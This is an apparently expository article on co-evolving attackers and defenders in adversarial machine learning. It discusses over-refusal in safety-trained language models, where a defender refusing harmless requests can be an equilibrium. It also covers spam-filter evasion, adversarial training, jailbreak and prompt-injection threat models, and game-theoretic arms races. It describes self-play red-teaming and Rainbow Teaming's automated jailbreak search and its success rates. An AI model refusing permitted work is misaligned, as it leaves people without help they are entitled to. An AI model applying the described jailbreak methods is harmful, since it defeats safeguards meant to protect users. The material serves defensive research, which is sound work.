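# Co-evolving attackers and defenders in adversarial machine learning

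## What it means to evolve attackers and defenders together

Adversarial machine learning is the study of machine-learning systems whose inputs come, at least in part, from someone who wants the system to fail. The field is older than current neural networks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it to work on the security of simpler classifiers, and distinguishes attacks that corrupt the examples a system learns from and attacks made once the system is in use. Developers often respond by running a program that searches for inputs on which the system fails, training the system to handle those inputs, and searching again. When the attacking program and the system keep adjusting to each other, the process resembles what biologists call co-evolution.

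### A spam filter and a spammer

Early statistical spam filters used naive Bayes, a method that treats each word of a message as a separate piece of evidence. For every word, the filter compares how often the word occurs in spam with how often it occurs in legitimate mail, and adds up the logarithms of these ratios:

$$\text{score}(x) = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i \mid \text{legitimate})}$$

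A spam filter can score each message and send those above a threshold to the junk folder. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) recounts that such filters did well at first, but spammers then began to insert words typical of ordinary mail and to break up suspicious words with stray punctuation. Engineers adapted the filters to these tricks, and the spammers moved on to new ones.

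The padding worked because each innocent word adds a negative term to the formula, so enough of them pull the total under the threshold while the sales pitch stays intact. Lowd and Meek call this a good word attack in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. The padded message is an adversarial input, which is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the model get it wrong.

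Dalvi and colleagues worked out how a spammer can best alter a message to get it past a filter. Each change lowers the message's score but has a cost, since a garbled advertisement sells less. The spammer therefore looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the message through, and makes them only if they cost less than delivery is worth. Suppose a message must lose 6 points to pass the filter and delivery is worth 10 units. Two changes that each remove 3 points are worth making if they cost 2 units each, but not if they cost 6 each, because the total of 12 would exceed the value of delivery. A filter designer who can do the same calculation can anticipate the altered messages. In experiments by Dalvi and colleagues, a filter built this way greatly outperformed the ordinary one.

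Their calculation assumes that each side knows all the other's costs and that the spammer knows the filter exactly. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called such perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how an attacker might learn enough about a filter to defeat it. Such assumptions make up a threat model, which defines what an attacker may change, know and try. The spammer, for example, may rewrite his own messages but not other people's, may or may not have a copy of the filter, and can send only a limited number of test emails before someone blocks his account. A claim that a filter is robust means little without a stated threat model.

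### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks made against it so that it learns to resist them. For image classifiers it has a standard form, which Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, set out. Split into the attacker's part and the defender's part, it reads

$$E_i(w) = \max_{d \in \Delta} L\big(f_w(x_i + d),\, y_i\big), \qquad \min_w \sum_i E_i(w)$$

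Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its correct label, $f_w$ the classifier with adjustable weights $w$, and $L$ a measure of its error. For each image, the attacker picks the change $d$ that makes the error largest, and $E_i$ is that worst error. Training then adjusts the weights to make the sum of these worst errors small. The set $\Delta$ of allowed changes is the threat model. A common choice lets every colour value move by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, which a person would hardly notice.

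Nobody can find the worst change exactly for a large network, so training relies on approximations. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes which direction to move each pixel to raise the error, then takes one full step that way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, moves back into the permitted range after any step that leaves it, and often starts again from several random points. PGD finds inputs that raise the error more, but it multiplies the computation needed for training roughly by the number of steps. Both methods compute fresh attacks against the current weights, so the attacks adapt to the defender, though the attacker's method never changes.

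### Attacks on language models and how to count them

Language models take text as input, and attacks on them differ in who writes that text. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get output that the model should not give. A prompt injection is an instruction meant to override those with higher authority, often placed in a web page, email or document that the model reads while working for an innocent user. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two call for different defences. A model can refuse a jailbreak, but when it meets a hidden injection, it must ignore the planted instruction and still use the material around it to finish the user's task.

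Their threat model for injections is unusually complete. The attacker can add text to the material the model retrieves, but cannot change the user's request, the developer's instructions or the model's weights. The attacker also knows which defence is in place and can try repeatedly while watching the results.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which the attack achieves its goal. The rate can differ considerably depending on which is counted. In *PISmith* (2026), a language model that learned to attack by trial and error succeeded in 87% of cases with one try, and in all of them when any of ten tries could count. A low rate can also mislead, because a defender that refuses every request stops all attacks but is useless. He et al. therefore also measured how many ordinary tasks a model completes. After one form of adversarial training, an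 8-billion-parameter Llama model completed 15% of them, down from 40%.

### Evolutionary search and the Red Queen

FGSM and PGD need access to a model's internals, and they suit inputs that can change by tiny amounts, which words cannot. Evolutionary search needs only a score for each candidate, which makes it attractive for attacks on text and on systems that reveal only their outputs.

*Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard loop. The search begins with a population of candidate solutions, which for our spammer might be perhaps two hundred versions of one message. Each candidate receives a fitness, a number that measures how well it does its job. The spammer's measure might be how far a message lowers the filter's score, minus a penalty for spoiling the advertisement. Selection favours fitter candidates as parents. Mutation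 makes small random changes to copies of them, and recombination joins parts of two parents. Old and new candidates then compete for places in the next generation, and the loop repeats until the search budget runs out. The population may fill up with near-copies of one good solution, a problem that algorithms such as MAP-Elites address by keeping different kinds of solution.

So far the filter has stood still. In co-evolution it moves as well, and each side's fitness depends on its current opponents. Dong and colleagues write the two updates as

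$$P_A^{t+1} = U_A(P_A^t;\, P_D^t), \qquad P_D^{t+1} = U_D(P_D^t;\, P_A^t)$$

where $P_A^t$ and $P_D^t$ are the populations of attackers and defenders in round $t$, and $U_A$ and $U_D$ are the procedures that produce the next ones. A spam message can lose all its fitness between two rounds without a letter of it having changed. This also separates an arms race from the ordinary drift of data over time. Dalvi and colleagues note that methods built for drift let the data change, but do not let the change depend on the classifier itself.

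In biology, the Red Queen hypothesis describes this predicament. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as the idea that organisms must keep evolving merely to hold their place among others that evolve too. The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, where the Red Queen tells Alice that "it takes all the running you can do, to keep in the same place".

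If attackers succeed half the time in both round 1 and round 50, both sides may have improved enormously, neither may have improved, or they may have cycled through strategies that each beat the last. Scores against the current opponent cannot distinguish these cases, so measuring progress requires an outside benchmark.

### How often each side gets to respond

The simplest arrangement is attack then patch. He and colleagues describe a typical version in which an attacker learns to defeat a frozen model, the developers collect every successful attack, and the model then trains on the collection. The attacker never meets the hardened model, so the two do not strictly co-evolve. Developers can inspect and reuse the collection, but it records the weaknesses of a model they have since replaced.

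In alternating rounds, the attacker can respond to each new defense. In Dalvi and colleagues' spam game, the filter initially assumes that mail is honest, the spammer finds the best response to that filter, the filter's designers find the best response to that spammer, and so on. Dong and colleagues review DARWIN, a recent system for language models that keeps a pool of jailbreak strategies, retains and refines those that still beat the current safeguard, and uses new discoveries to train the next safeguard.

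Simultaneous training removes the wait between rounds. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a form of self-play in which a single model is both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request, the defender answers it, and both roles learn from a separate model's judgment of the exchange. Some of the requests are harmless, and the attacker also wins if the defender refuses one of those, so the defender can't win by refusing everything. Liu and colleagues argue that attack-then-patch training leaves attackers specialising in obsolete weaknesses while defenders lag behind new ones. The argument is plausible, but it leaves open whether training the two sides together improves them overall. The boundary between alternating and simultaneous training also isn't sharp, since the two become more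 alike as the alternating rounds get shorter.

### Three meanings of overfitting

In the ordinary sense, a model overfits when it does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Researchers in this field use the word for three separate failures.

In robust overfitting, the defender keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images while getting worse at resisting the same kind of attack on new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter observed this in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Under PGD attack, the error on test images rose from a low of 43.2% to 51.4% by the end of training. Stopping training early avoids most of the damage. More data also helps. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), training with 20 million generated images largely removed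 the effect.

In catastrophic overfitting, the defender learns to resist a crude attack but loses its resistance to a more thorough search over the same permitted changes. Wong and colleagues, who named the problem, trained a classifier on one-step attacks that always started from the unaltered image. It labelled 85% of clean images correctly, but none under a 50-step PGD attack. Starting the one-step attack from a random point instead raised accuracy under the PGD attack to 44%. The collapse can be abrupt. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) recorded a fall in accuracy under a stronger attack from 45% to 0.5% within a single pass through the training data, while the classifier still resisted the one-step attack and nothing in the training loop looked wrong.

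The most important failure in an arms race is overfitting to known attacks, where a defender resists the attacks used in training but remains vulnerable to others within the same threat model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) gives a probable example from guard models, which screen prompts before another model answers them. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks but 33.8% on 145 prompts newly written for the study. The new prompts may have been harder, and the comparison does not show what the guard was trained on. But another guard, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, scored only 6.5 points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones, so difficulty alone probably does not explain Qwen3Guard's drop.

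A defense has overfitted to known attacks only if it fails against other attacks that its threat model allows. A classifier trained to withstand small changes to pixels has not overfitted in this sense if a rotated photograph fools it, because its threat model did not allow rotation.

### Five levels of test

How much a successful defence proves depends on where the test attacks came from. The scale below runs from attacks already used against the defender to attacks by people who set out to break it.

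| Level | Source of the attacks | What resistance shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replayed training attacks | Training had an effect | Whether the defender has only memorised them |
| 2 | Fresh attacks from the same attacker | The lesson extends beyond the stored examples | Whether the attacker could adjust to the new defender |
| 3 | The same search, run anew on the hardened defender | This search, with this budget, no longer finds a way in | Weaknesses that this kind of search tends to miss |
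| 4 | A different attack method | Resistance carries over to a search that played no part in training | Weaknesses that both methods miss |
| 5 | Skilled people who know the defence | Deliberate, informed effort failed | What more time, money or ingenuity would find |

If a defender falls to replayed attacks, no harder test is needed to establish that it has failed, but surviving them shows very little. Catastrophic overfitting illustrates the gap between the third and fourth levels. Pan's classifier withstood new one-step attacks computed against its current weights, but failed almost completely against PGD.

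Tests on the same level can differ in difficulty. An attack from an unfamiliar source may still be a fixed text written for another system. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which presents a defence that rewrites prompts before they reach a model, distinguishes attackers who know that a defence exists from those who do not. Its experiments use fixed attacks, so they directly measure only the unaware kind. By contrast, two of the three unseen attacks that He and colleagues used revised their text after each failure, for up to about 250 attempts per task. Both tests may belong on the fourth level, but the second is much harder to pass.

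Descriptions of such tests often rely on the word "adaptive", which He and colleagues warn has two meanings. Machine-learning researchers tend to use it for an attacker who knows the defence, while security researchers tend to use it for one who refines an attack through repeated contact with the target. Both meanings cover an attack adjusted to the particular defence under test, but a person who has read the defence's source code may find quite different weaknesses from a program that has made 250 blind attempts.

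## What theory predicts about an arms race

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. An attacker and a defender play roughly such a game, and John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has a stable solution. Developers can use that solution to judge the best a defender could do. Determining whether training reaches the solution is harder than proving that it exists.

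### Three defences and three attacks

Suppose a defender can choose among three defences and an attacker among three attacks. Each entry $a_{ij}$ in the table is the success rate of attack $j$ against defence $i$.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| D2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| D3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A cautious defender assumes that the attacker will find the most damaging attack, and looks for the defence that limits the damage:

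$$\min_i \max_j a_{ij} = 0.9$$

The formula has the same form as the one for adversarial training, but with a list of three attacks instead of all the permitted changes to an image. It gives no reason to prefer any of the defences here, because each has an attack that beats it 90% of the time.

Suppose the two sides take turns, each playing its best response, the option that does best against the opponent's current choice. The attacker picks A2 against D1 and succeeds 90% of the time. The defender moves to D2, which cuts A2's success rate to 10%. The attacker switches to A3, which brings the success rate back to 90%. The defender then moves to D3, the attacker to A1, and the defender back to D1, after which the same six moves repeat.

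Each new defence scored 0.1 against the latest attack. A developer who recorded only those scores would see three successful upgrades, although the worst case stayed at 0.9.

The defender can do better by choosing at random. If it uses each defence a third of the time, A1 succeeds at a rate of $(0.1 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 = 0.5$, and so do A2 and A3. An attacker who mixes the three attacks evenly also gets 0.5, whatever the defender does. This pair of mixtures is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities with which the defender and the attacker choose their options, and $V(p,q) = \sum_{i,j} p_i\, a_{ij}\, q_j$ is the resulting success rate, an equilibrium $(p^*, q^*)$ satisfies

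$$V(p^*, q) \;\le\; V(p^*, q^*) \;\le\; V(p, q^*) \quad \text{for all } p \text{ and } q.$$

If neither side randomises, whoever moves last can respond to the other's choice, so the attacker's success rate is 0.9 when the attacker moves last and 0.1 when the defender does. If both sides randomise, the rate is 0.5 in either order, provided that the attacker doesn't learn which defence the defender has drawn.

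That figure is for a single attempt. An attacker who may try three times, with a fresh draw each time, gets through at least once in 87.5% of cases. The equilibrium also depends on which attacks and defences are in the table. A fourth defence that held every attack to a success rate of 0.4 would beat the mixture, and a fourth attack might make the mixture much less effective.

### Cycling, forgetting, disengagement and stagnation

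In 1979, the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs described four possible outcomes of an arms race between species. One side may drive the other extinct, one side may reach its optimum at the other's expense, both may settle at a local optimum, or the two may cycle endlessly. They did not list unlimited improvement as an outcome. Programmers who evolve competing populations have seen similar results.

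Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, studied the suspected cause of cycling, the failure in the table above. They call this cause intransitive superiority, where A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. The population then returns to old strategies even though every step looked like an improvement.

Watson and Pollack demonstrated the effect in games whose players are just numbers. In a simple intransitive game, each player is a pair of numbers, and the winner is the player with the larger number in the position where the two pairs are closest. Then (1, 6) beats (4, 5), because they are closest in the second position, and (4, 5) beats (2, 4) for the same reason. But (2, 4) beats (1, 6), because those two are closest in the first. Watson and Pollack also found that a population can oscillate without any intransitivity, because strategies have several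 dimensions and recent matches depended on only some of them.

Forgetting is the loss of a skill that current opponents no longer test. A spam filter might drop its rule against a trick because no spammer has used the trick for a year, and the trick then works again. Every cycle involves forgetting, but a defender can also forget without a cycle, through random drift.

Disengagement occurs when one side gets so far ahead that results no longer distinguish better players from worse ones. Suppose each player is a single number and the larger number wins. If every attacker is above 80 and every defender is below 50, the attackers win every match. A defender at 49 then scores no better than one at 12, so selection can't favor the better defender, and both populations drift. Language models can get stuck in much the same way. In training, Liu and colleagues subtract the average reward from each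 attack's reward, so when all attacks fail alike, the attacker learns nothing from the outcome.

In 1998, Ficici and Pollack described mediocre stable states, in which both sides stop innovating while their play is still poor. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) treats this outcome, along with the collapse of one side, as a central difficulty in designing an arms race. For example, a spammer and a filter might settle on crude spam that the filter catches half the time. No small edit to the message or the filter helps either side, although a completely different message would help the spammer. The pair is therefore not at a Nash equilibrium of the full game, but a search limited to small changes can't reveal that.

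*Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) attributes many of these problems to the lack of a fixed standard of comparison. Watson and Pollack call a player's results against its current opponents its "perceived performance". Cycles, such as those Kumar and colleagues measured among programs competing in the game Core War, show up only on an external measure, not in perceived performance.

### Remembering old opponents and rewarding rare skills

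Rosin and Belew proposed two widely used remedies in *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution* (1997). The first is a hall of fame, which stores the best individual from each side at the end of each generation. The algorithm tests new candidates against a sample of these stored opponents as well as the current ones, so a defender that has forgotten a sampled attack loses fitness at once.

Memory changes the course of the three-by-three game. Suppose the game starts again from D1. The attacker finds A2, the defender moves to D2, and the attacker finds A3. The hall of fame now holds A2 and A3. Their average success rate is 0.7 against D1, 0.5 against D2 and 0.3 against D3, so the defender picks D3. The attacker answers with A1. With A1 added to the hall of fame, the average success rate is 0.5 against every defence, so none looks better than the others. The hall of fame has revealed the cycle,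 but it cannot supply a defence that handles all three attacks, because the table doesn't contain one.

An archive also has drawbacks. Testing takes longer as the archive grows, and old opponents may be a poor guide to new ones. Some experimenters have found that individuals evolved with a hall of fame make steadier progress against their own ancestors, yet lose to individuals evolved without one.

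Rosin and Belew's other remedy, competitive fitness sharing, protects unusual skills. Each opponent is worth one point, which all the players that beat it divide equally. If $B_i$ is the set of opponents that player $i$ beats, and $N_j$ is the number of players that beat opponent $j$, then

$$f_i = \sum_{j \in B_i} \frac{1}{N_j}$$

Suppose a population has ten defenders and faces three attacks. Nine defenders block the first two attacks, and the tenth blocks only the third. If fitness is the number of attacks blocked, the nine score 2 and the tenth scores 1, so the tenth will probably die out, leaving no defender that blocks the third attack. Fitness sharing divides the point for each attack equally among the defenders that block it, so each of the nine scores $1/9 + 1/9 \approx 0.22$ and the tenth scores 1.

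Neither method helps much once the sides have disengaged, because an opponent that nobody beats adds nothing to anyone's score. For that case, Cartlidge and Bullock proposed rewarding attackers most when they win often but not always, so that the defenders still have something to learn from.

### Responding to a mixture of opponents

In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, each player in each round makes the best response to the average of all the opponent's past moves, rather than to the latest move alone. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that these averages approach an equilibrium in any finite zero-sum game.

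In the three-by-three game, the first three rounds are the same as before: D1 and A2, D2 and A3, D3 and A1. Both records are then even, so every option ties. If the players break ties by continuing in the same order, the defender keeps cycling through D1, D2 and D3 forever. But a defender who draws at random from its record has a worst case of 0.9 after one round, 0.7 after two and 0.5 after three. The worst case rises to 0.6 after four rounds and is 0.504 after a hundred.

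The protection from fictitious play therefore comes from averaging over past defences, while the most recent defence remains as easy to beat as the first. A developer who trains a model by self-play and releases only the last version doesn't get this protection. To get it, the developer would have to keep many past versions and choose among them at random, or train a new model to imitate the mixture.

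Policy-space response oracles, a method that Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, extend this idea to games with too many strategies to list. Each side keeps a small pool of trained strategies, and the procedure repeats four steps:

1. Play every defender in the pool against every attacker and record the results in a table.
2. Solve that small table for its equilibrium mixtures.
3. Train a new attacker against the defenders' mixture, and a new defender against the attackers' mixture. The training procedure is the "oracle".
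4. Add the newcomers to the pools, and stop when neither side can find one that improves on its current result.

Suppose the pools hold only D1, D2, A1 and A2. At equilibrium, the defender plays D1 a third of the time and D2 two-thirds of the time, and each attack has a success rate of about 0.37. The attacker's oracle then finds A3, which has a success rate of 0.77 against that mixture. Once A3 is added, the defender shifts to two-thirds D1 and one-third D2, and the equilibrium success rate rises to 0.63. The defender's oracle then finds D3, which cuts the success rate of the attacker's mixture to 0.23. Adding D3 completes the table and lowers the equilibrium success rate to 0.5.

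If the attacker's training had missed A3, the procedure would have stopped at 0.37 and reported an equilibrium, leaving the defender overfitted to known attacks. The method solves the small table exactly, but the quality of its result depends on how well it searches for new attacks.

Finding an equilibrium doesn't guarantee keeping it. Benford and Lehre developed a way to prove when a co-evolutionary algorithm reliably keeps a Nash equilibrium it has found. In a separate analysis of combinatorial games, they proved that one algorithm finds an optimal strategy with high probability in an abstract game, but they say the theory of how to avoid the known failures is limited. Training two language models against each other is very different from the cases covered by any existing proof.

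### A safety guarantee at equilibrium

Liu and colleagues nevertheless offer a guarantee for language models. They motivate their self-play method, Self-RedTeam, with an idealised game. The attacker writes a prompt $y_A$, the defender returns a response $y_D$, and a judge gives the exchange a reward $r$ between −1 and 1. An unsafe response earns −1, a safe one earns at least 0, and a plain refusal earns exactly 0. The attacker wants the reward to be low and the defender wants it to be high:

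$$\min_{\pi_A} \max_{\pi_D} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(y_A, y_D)\big]$$

$\pi_A$ and $\pi_D$ are the policies, or rules, that the attacker and defender use to decide what to write. According to the theorem, at a Nash equilibrium the defender responds safely to every possible prompt.

To prove this, suppose the equilibrium defender gave an unsafe response to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the reward to −1, so the equilibrium reward would have to be −1 or lower. But then the defender could raise the reward to 0 by refusing everything. Neither side can gain by changing strategy at an equilibrium, so no such prompt exists.

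The proof of this result does not use co-evolution. The result is stronger than in the three-by-three game, where half of all attacks succeed at equilibrium. The difference comes entirely from refusal, which amounts to a fourth defence against which every attack has a success rate of 0.

The proof also doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They report that, during training, the defender avoided harm in nearly all its exchanges with the current attacker. This is perceived performance in Watson and Pollack's sense. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way still gave harmful responses to 37% of the adversarial prompts in one benchmark.

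"Safe" in the theorem means safe according to the judge. If the judge wrongly approves a harmful response, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it and the defender has no reason to stop giving it, so the error can persist at equilibrium. Liu and colleagues checked for dependence on one judge by training with one classifier, Qwen3Guard, and scoring the result with another, WildGuard. Safety still improved on most measures, so the gains are unlikely to come from one judge's quirks, but this test would not detect mistakes that both judges share.

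The theorem's "every possible prompt" excludes attacks spread over a conversation, because the attacker in the game sends a single message. In training, the attacker also rewrites requests from a fixed collection and is penalized for drifting far from the original model's writing style. It may settle where no nearby attack works, although a more distant one would.

A subtler gap is that the proof treats the response to a prompt as fixed, while language models generate text partly at random. If the defender's responses vary, the same reasoning shows only that the *average* reward for each prompt is at least 0. Suppose a safe, helpful answer to some prompt earns 0.25 and an unsafe one earns −1. A defender that gives the safe answer 80% of the time and the unsafe one 20% of the time averages exactly 0, so the attacker gains nothing by switching to that prompt. The theorem does rule out unsafe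 responses to requests where no response earns more than a refusal, and these probably include the most plainly harmful requests.

### When refusing everything is an equilibrium

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, accept the theorem but object that it allows useless defenders. A small example with one harmful and one harmless prompt illustrates their argument. The numbers are the defender's rewards.

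| Defender | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt | Average if half are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses only the harmful prompt | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Answers everything | −1 | 1 | 0 |

An attacker that tries to minimize the defender's reward will send only the harmful prompt. Refusing everything is then a best response, since no response to that prompt earns more than 0. The attacker can't push the reward of a defender that refuses everything below 0, so the two strategies form an equilibrium. The ideal defender, which refuses only the harmful prompt, is also in equilibrium with this attacker and earns the same reward, so the game's rewards don't favor either defender in training.

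La Malfa and colleagues reach this conclusion with a longer argument. They confine the attacker to strategies close to a reference attacker that already concentrates on prompts where a helpful response earns no reward. They prove that a small departure from the reference can raise the defender's best achievable reward only slightly, and then require that this reward not rise above 0. The example doesn't need this restriction, because it only requires a single prompt for which refusal is the best response.

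The objection holds against the idealised game but is weaker against the training that Liu and colleagues carried out, in which half the requests were harmless and the defender lost reward for refusing them. In the last column of the table, refusing everything earns 0 and the ideal defender earns 0.5, so blanket refusal is no longer a best response.

The ideal defender has to recognise which prompts are harmful, and the attacker tries to make that difficult. A defender that can't tell harmful prompts from harmless ones can only answer everything or refuse everything. The two policies score equally when half the prompts are harmful, and refusing everything scores better when more than half are. Over-refusal also happens in practice. Before self-play, a Llama model complied with 98% of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts. After Liu and colleagues trained it with a version of their method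 that left out private reasoning before each reply, it complied with 53%. With the full method, it complied with 94%.

The extra rules also complicate the guarantee. Liu and colleagues treat them as limits on each side's policies: a permitted defender must not refuse harmless requests, and a permitted attacker must remain able to produce such requests. They state that the theorem still applies unchanged, but the proof as written doesn't establish this. It requires that the defender be free to refuse everything, which the rules forbid, and that the attacker be free to send the same successful prompt every time, which the rules may also forbid. One could repair the proof by assuming that some permitted defender refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one safely, but that comes close to assuming that the problem has been solved.

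### One set of weights for both sides

The other objection from La Malfa and colleagues concerns the decision to train one model in both roles. If $\theta$ stands for the shared weights, they write the combined update as

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(y_A, y_D)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_D \mid y_A) \;-\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_A)\big)\Big]$$

Each gradient is the direction in which to move the weights to make a piece of text more likely. When the defender earns a positive reward, the update makes its response more likely and the failed attack less likely. When an attack succeeds, the update makes the harmful response less likely and the attack more likely. La Malfa and colleagues argue that these adjustments conflict because they change the same weights. The model drifts towards attacks it can already handle, and the pressure on the defender weakens.

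The formula shows only that the two roles can interfere. A separate attacker would also learn to avoid attacks that fail. La Malfa and colleagues also calculate how a step that improves the defender affects the attacker's objective, but in a zero-sum game the defender's gain is the attacker's loss whether or not they share weights. Their formula omits the instructions that assign the model its role, which a large network might use to keep the two behaviours separate.

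Liu and colleagues' own experiments provide some evidence for interference. During training, their Llama model refused about 25% of the requests to write an attack, while the Qwen models almost never refused. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Llama's existing tendency to refuse too much. But a version of Llama with its refusal behaviour removed before training still refused 7% of the time. That model had complied with nearly every harmful request before training, so its attacker probably learned to refuse from the defender.

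La Malfa and colleagues tested the idea by separating the roles. They froze the original model and trained two small sets of additional weights, called adapters, one for the attacker and one for the defender. They then measured how often this attacker and one that shared its weights with the defender succeeded on 100 harmful requests, as judged by another language model. Against the same untrained 3-billion-parameter model, the separate attacker succeeded 35% of the time and the shared one 18%. With 7 billion parameters, the rates were 24% and 9%.

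These gaps are too large to be sampling noise, but shared weights may not explain all of them. The adapter method also changed the number of trainable weights, so a cleaner experiment would train two full copies of the model under the original settings. At the smaller size, the shared attacker often produced comments about how to improve a prompt instead of an attack. A stronger attacker also did not always produce a stronger defender. At 14 billion parameters, the shared model did better on most of the harmful-prompt tests than the one with separate adapters.

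## Searching for many different attacks with MAP-Elites

In the three-by-three game, a search that missed one attack led to the wrong equilibrium. Ordinary evolutionary search is likely to miss attacks because its population can fill up with near-copies of one attack. Quality-diversity search instead looks for many good solutions that differ in chosen ways. Its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, is simple enough to work through by hand.

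### The algorithm

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) presented MAP-Elites as a general tool for science and engineering. An ordinary search for a fast robot returns the fastest one it finds, while MAP-Elites returns the fastest one it finds for each combination of, say, height and weight.

The user supplies a fitness function $f(x)$ and a descriptor $b(x)$, which decides which cell of a grid a solution belongs to. The grid of stored solutions is the archive, and the occupant of a cell is its elite. The search then runs as follows:

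1. Generate some random solutions and place each in its cell. If two land in the same cell, keep the fitter one.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and copy its elite.
3. Alter the copy at random, or combine it with another elite, to make a new candidate $x'$.
4. Measure the candidate's fitness and descriptor.
5. Store the candidate if its cell is empty or holds a less fit elite. Otherwise discard it.
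6. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

If $A(c)$ is the elite in cell $c$, the rule in step 5 is

$$A(b(x')) \leftarrow x' \quad \text{if } A(b(x')) \text{ is empty or } f(x') > f\big(A(b(x'))\big)$$

Solutions compete only with others in the same cell, so a mediocre one survives until a better one appears in that cell. Until then, it can have descendants elsewhere in the grid. In an early experiment with small pattern-recognising networks, Mouret and Clune found that most elites had a parent from a nearby cell, but their longer lineages passed through many regions. MAP-Elites also found better individual networks than an evolutionary algorithm that selected for performance alone. Clune and two other colleagues had already used MAP-Elites to evolve images that fool image classifiers.

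### A small grid of trivia questions

Suppose a developer wants trivia questions that a small language model gets wrong. The archive has three topics and two lengths, with "short" meaning up to 40 characters. A question's fitness is the share of ten attempts that the model gets wrong. The scores below are invented.

The search starts with two questions. "What is the capital of Australia?" enters the short geography cell with a fitness of 0.1, because the model answers Sydney once in ten attempts. "How many hearts does an octopus have?" enters the short nature cell with 0.4. Three rounds might then go like this:

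1. The search picks the Australian question and changes its topic and length: "In which city did Australia's parliament meet before it moved to Canberra in 1927?" The answer is Melbourne, but the model answers Sydney eight times out of ten. The long history cell is empty, so the question enters it with 0.8.
2. The search picks the octopus question and changes the animal: "How many hearts does a squid have?" The model gets this wrong three times. The octopus question already holds the cell with 0.4, so the search discards the new one.
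3. The search picks the parliament question and applies the idea of a relocated capital to another country: "What is the capital of Myanmar?" The model answers Yangon instead of Naypyidaw five times. The new question's 0.5 beats the Australian question's 0.1, so it takes over the short geography cell.

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | Capital of Myanmar (0.5) | empty |
| History | empty | Australia's parliament (0.8) |
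| Nature | Octopus hearts (0.4) | empty |

A search that kept only the better of the two starting questions would have dropped the Australian question. MAP-Elites kept it, and it became the parent of the strongest question in the archive and the grandparent of its own replacement. This is an example of goal switching, in which the search uses one cell's elite to find a solution for another cell. Three cells are still empty, and more rounds may not fill them all, because there may be no question that fits a given cell or the search may fail to find one.

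*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) ran a search of this kind. Its archive sorted questions by topic, length and question word. A question had a fitness of 1 if a larger model answered it better than the target did. Any other question could still enter an empty cell with a fitness of 0.1, but only so that it could serve as a parent. The search filled 97% of the archive, compared with 90% for a version that wrote every question from scratch, and its questions had a higher average fitness.

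### Rainbow Teaming

The main experiments in *Rainbow Teaming* searched for jailbreaks. The archive was a 10 by 10 grid, with risk categories such as fraud and self-harm along one axis and attack styles such as role play and misspelling along the other. Language models carried out most of the steps in the search.

In each iteration, the program picks a stored prompt at random and a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current attacks are weak. A mutator, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, rewrites the prompt once to fit the new risk category and once to fit the new style. A similarity filter discards the result if it shares too much wording with its parent. Otherwise, the target model answers the new prompt, and a judge compares this answer with the answer to the cell's current elite. The cell then stores whichever prompt produced the more harmful answer.

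This reverses the original order, in which the algorithm measures a finished candidate to find its cell. Choosing the cell first keeps the mutator from skipping whole categories, but no classifier checks that a prompt filed under "role play" uses role play.

After 2,000 iterations against Llama 2-chat 7B, 92% of the 100 prompts in the archive drew unsafe answers according to GPT-4. The figure was 95% according to Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta that also checked whether the answer matched the intended risk category. These rates are the share of cells that hold a working attack after a long search, so they are much higher than the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Llama 3-Instruct 8B did no better, although the Llama models were among the safest that anyone could download in 2024. Two less protected models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, had rates of 98%.

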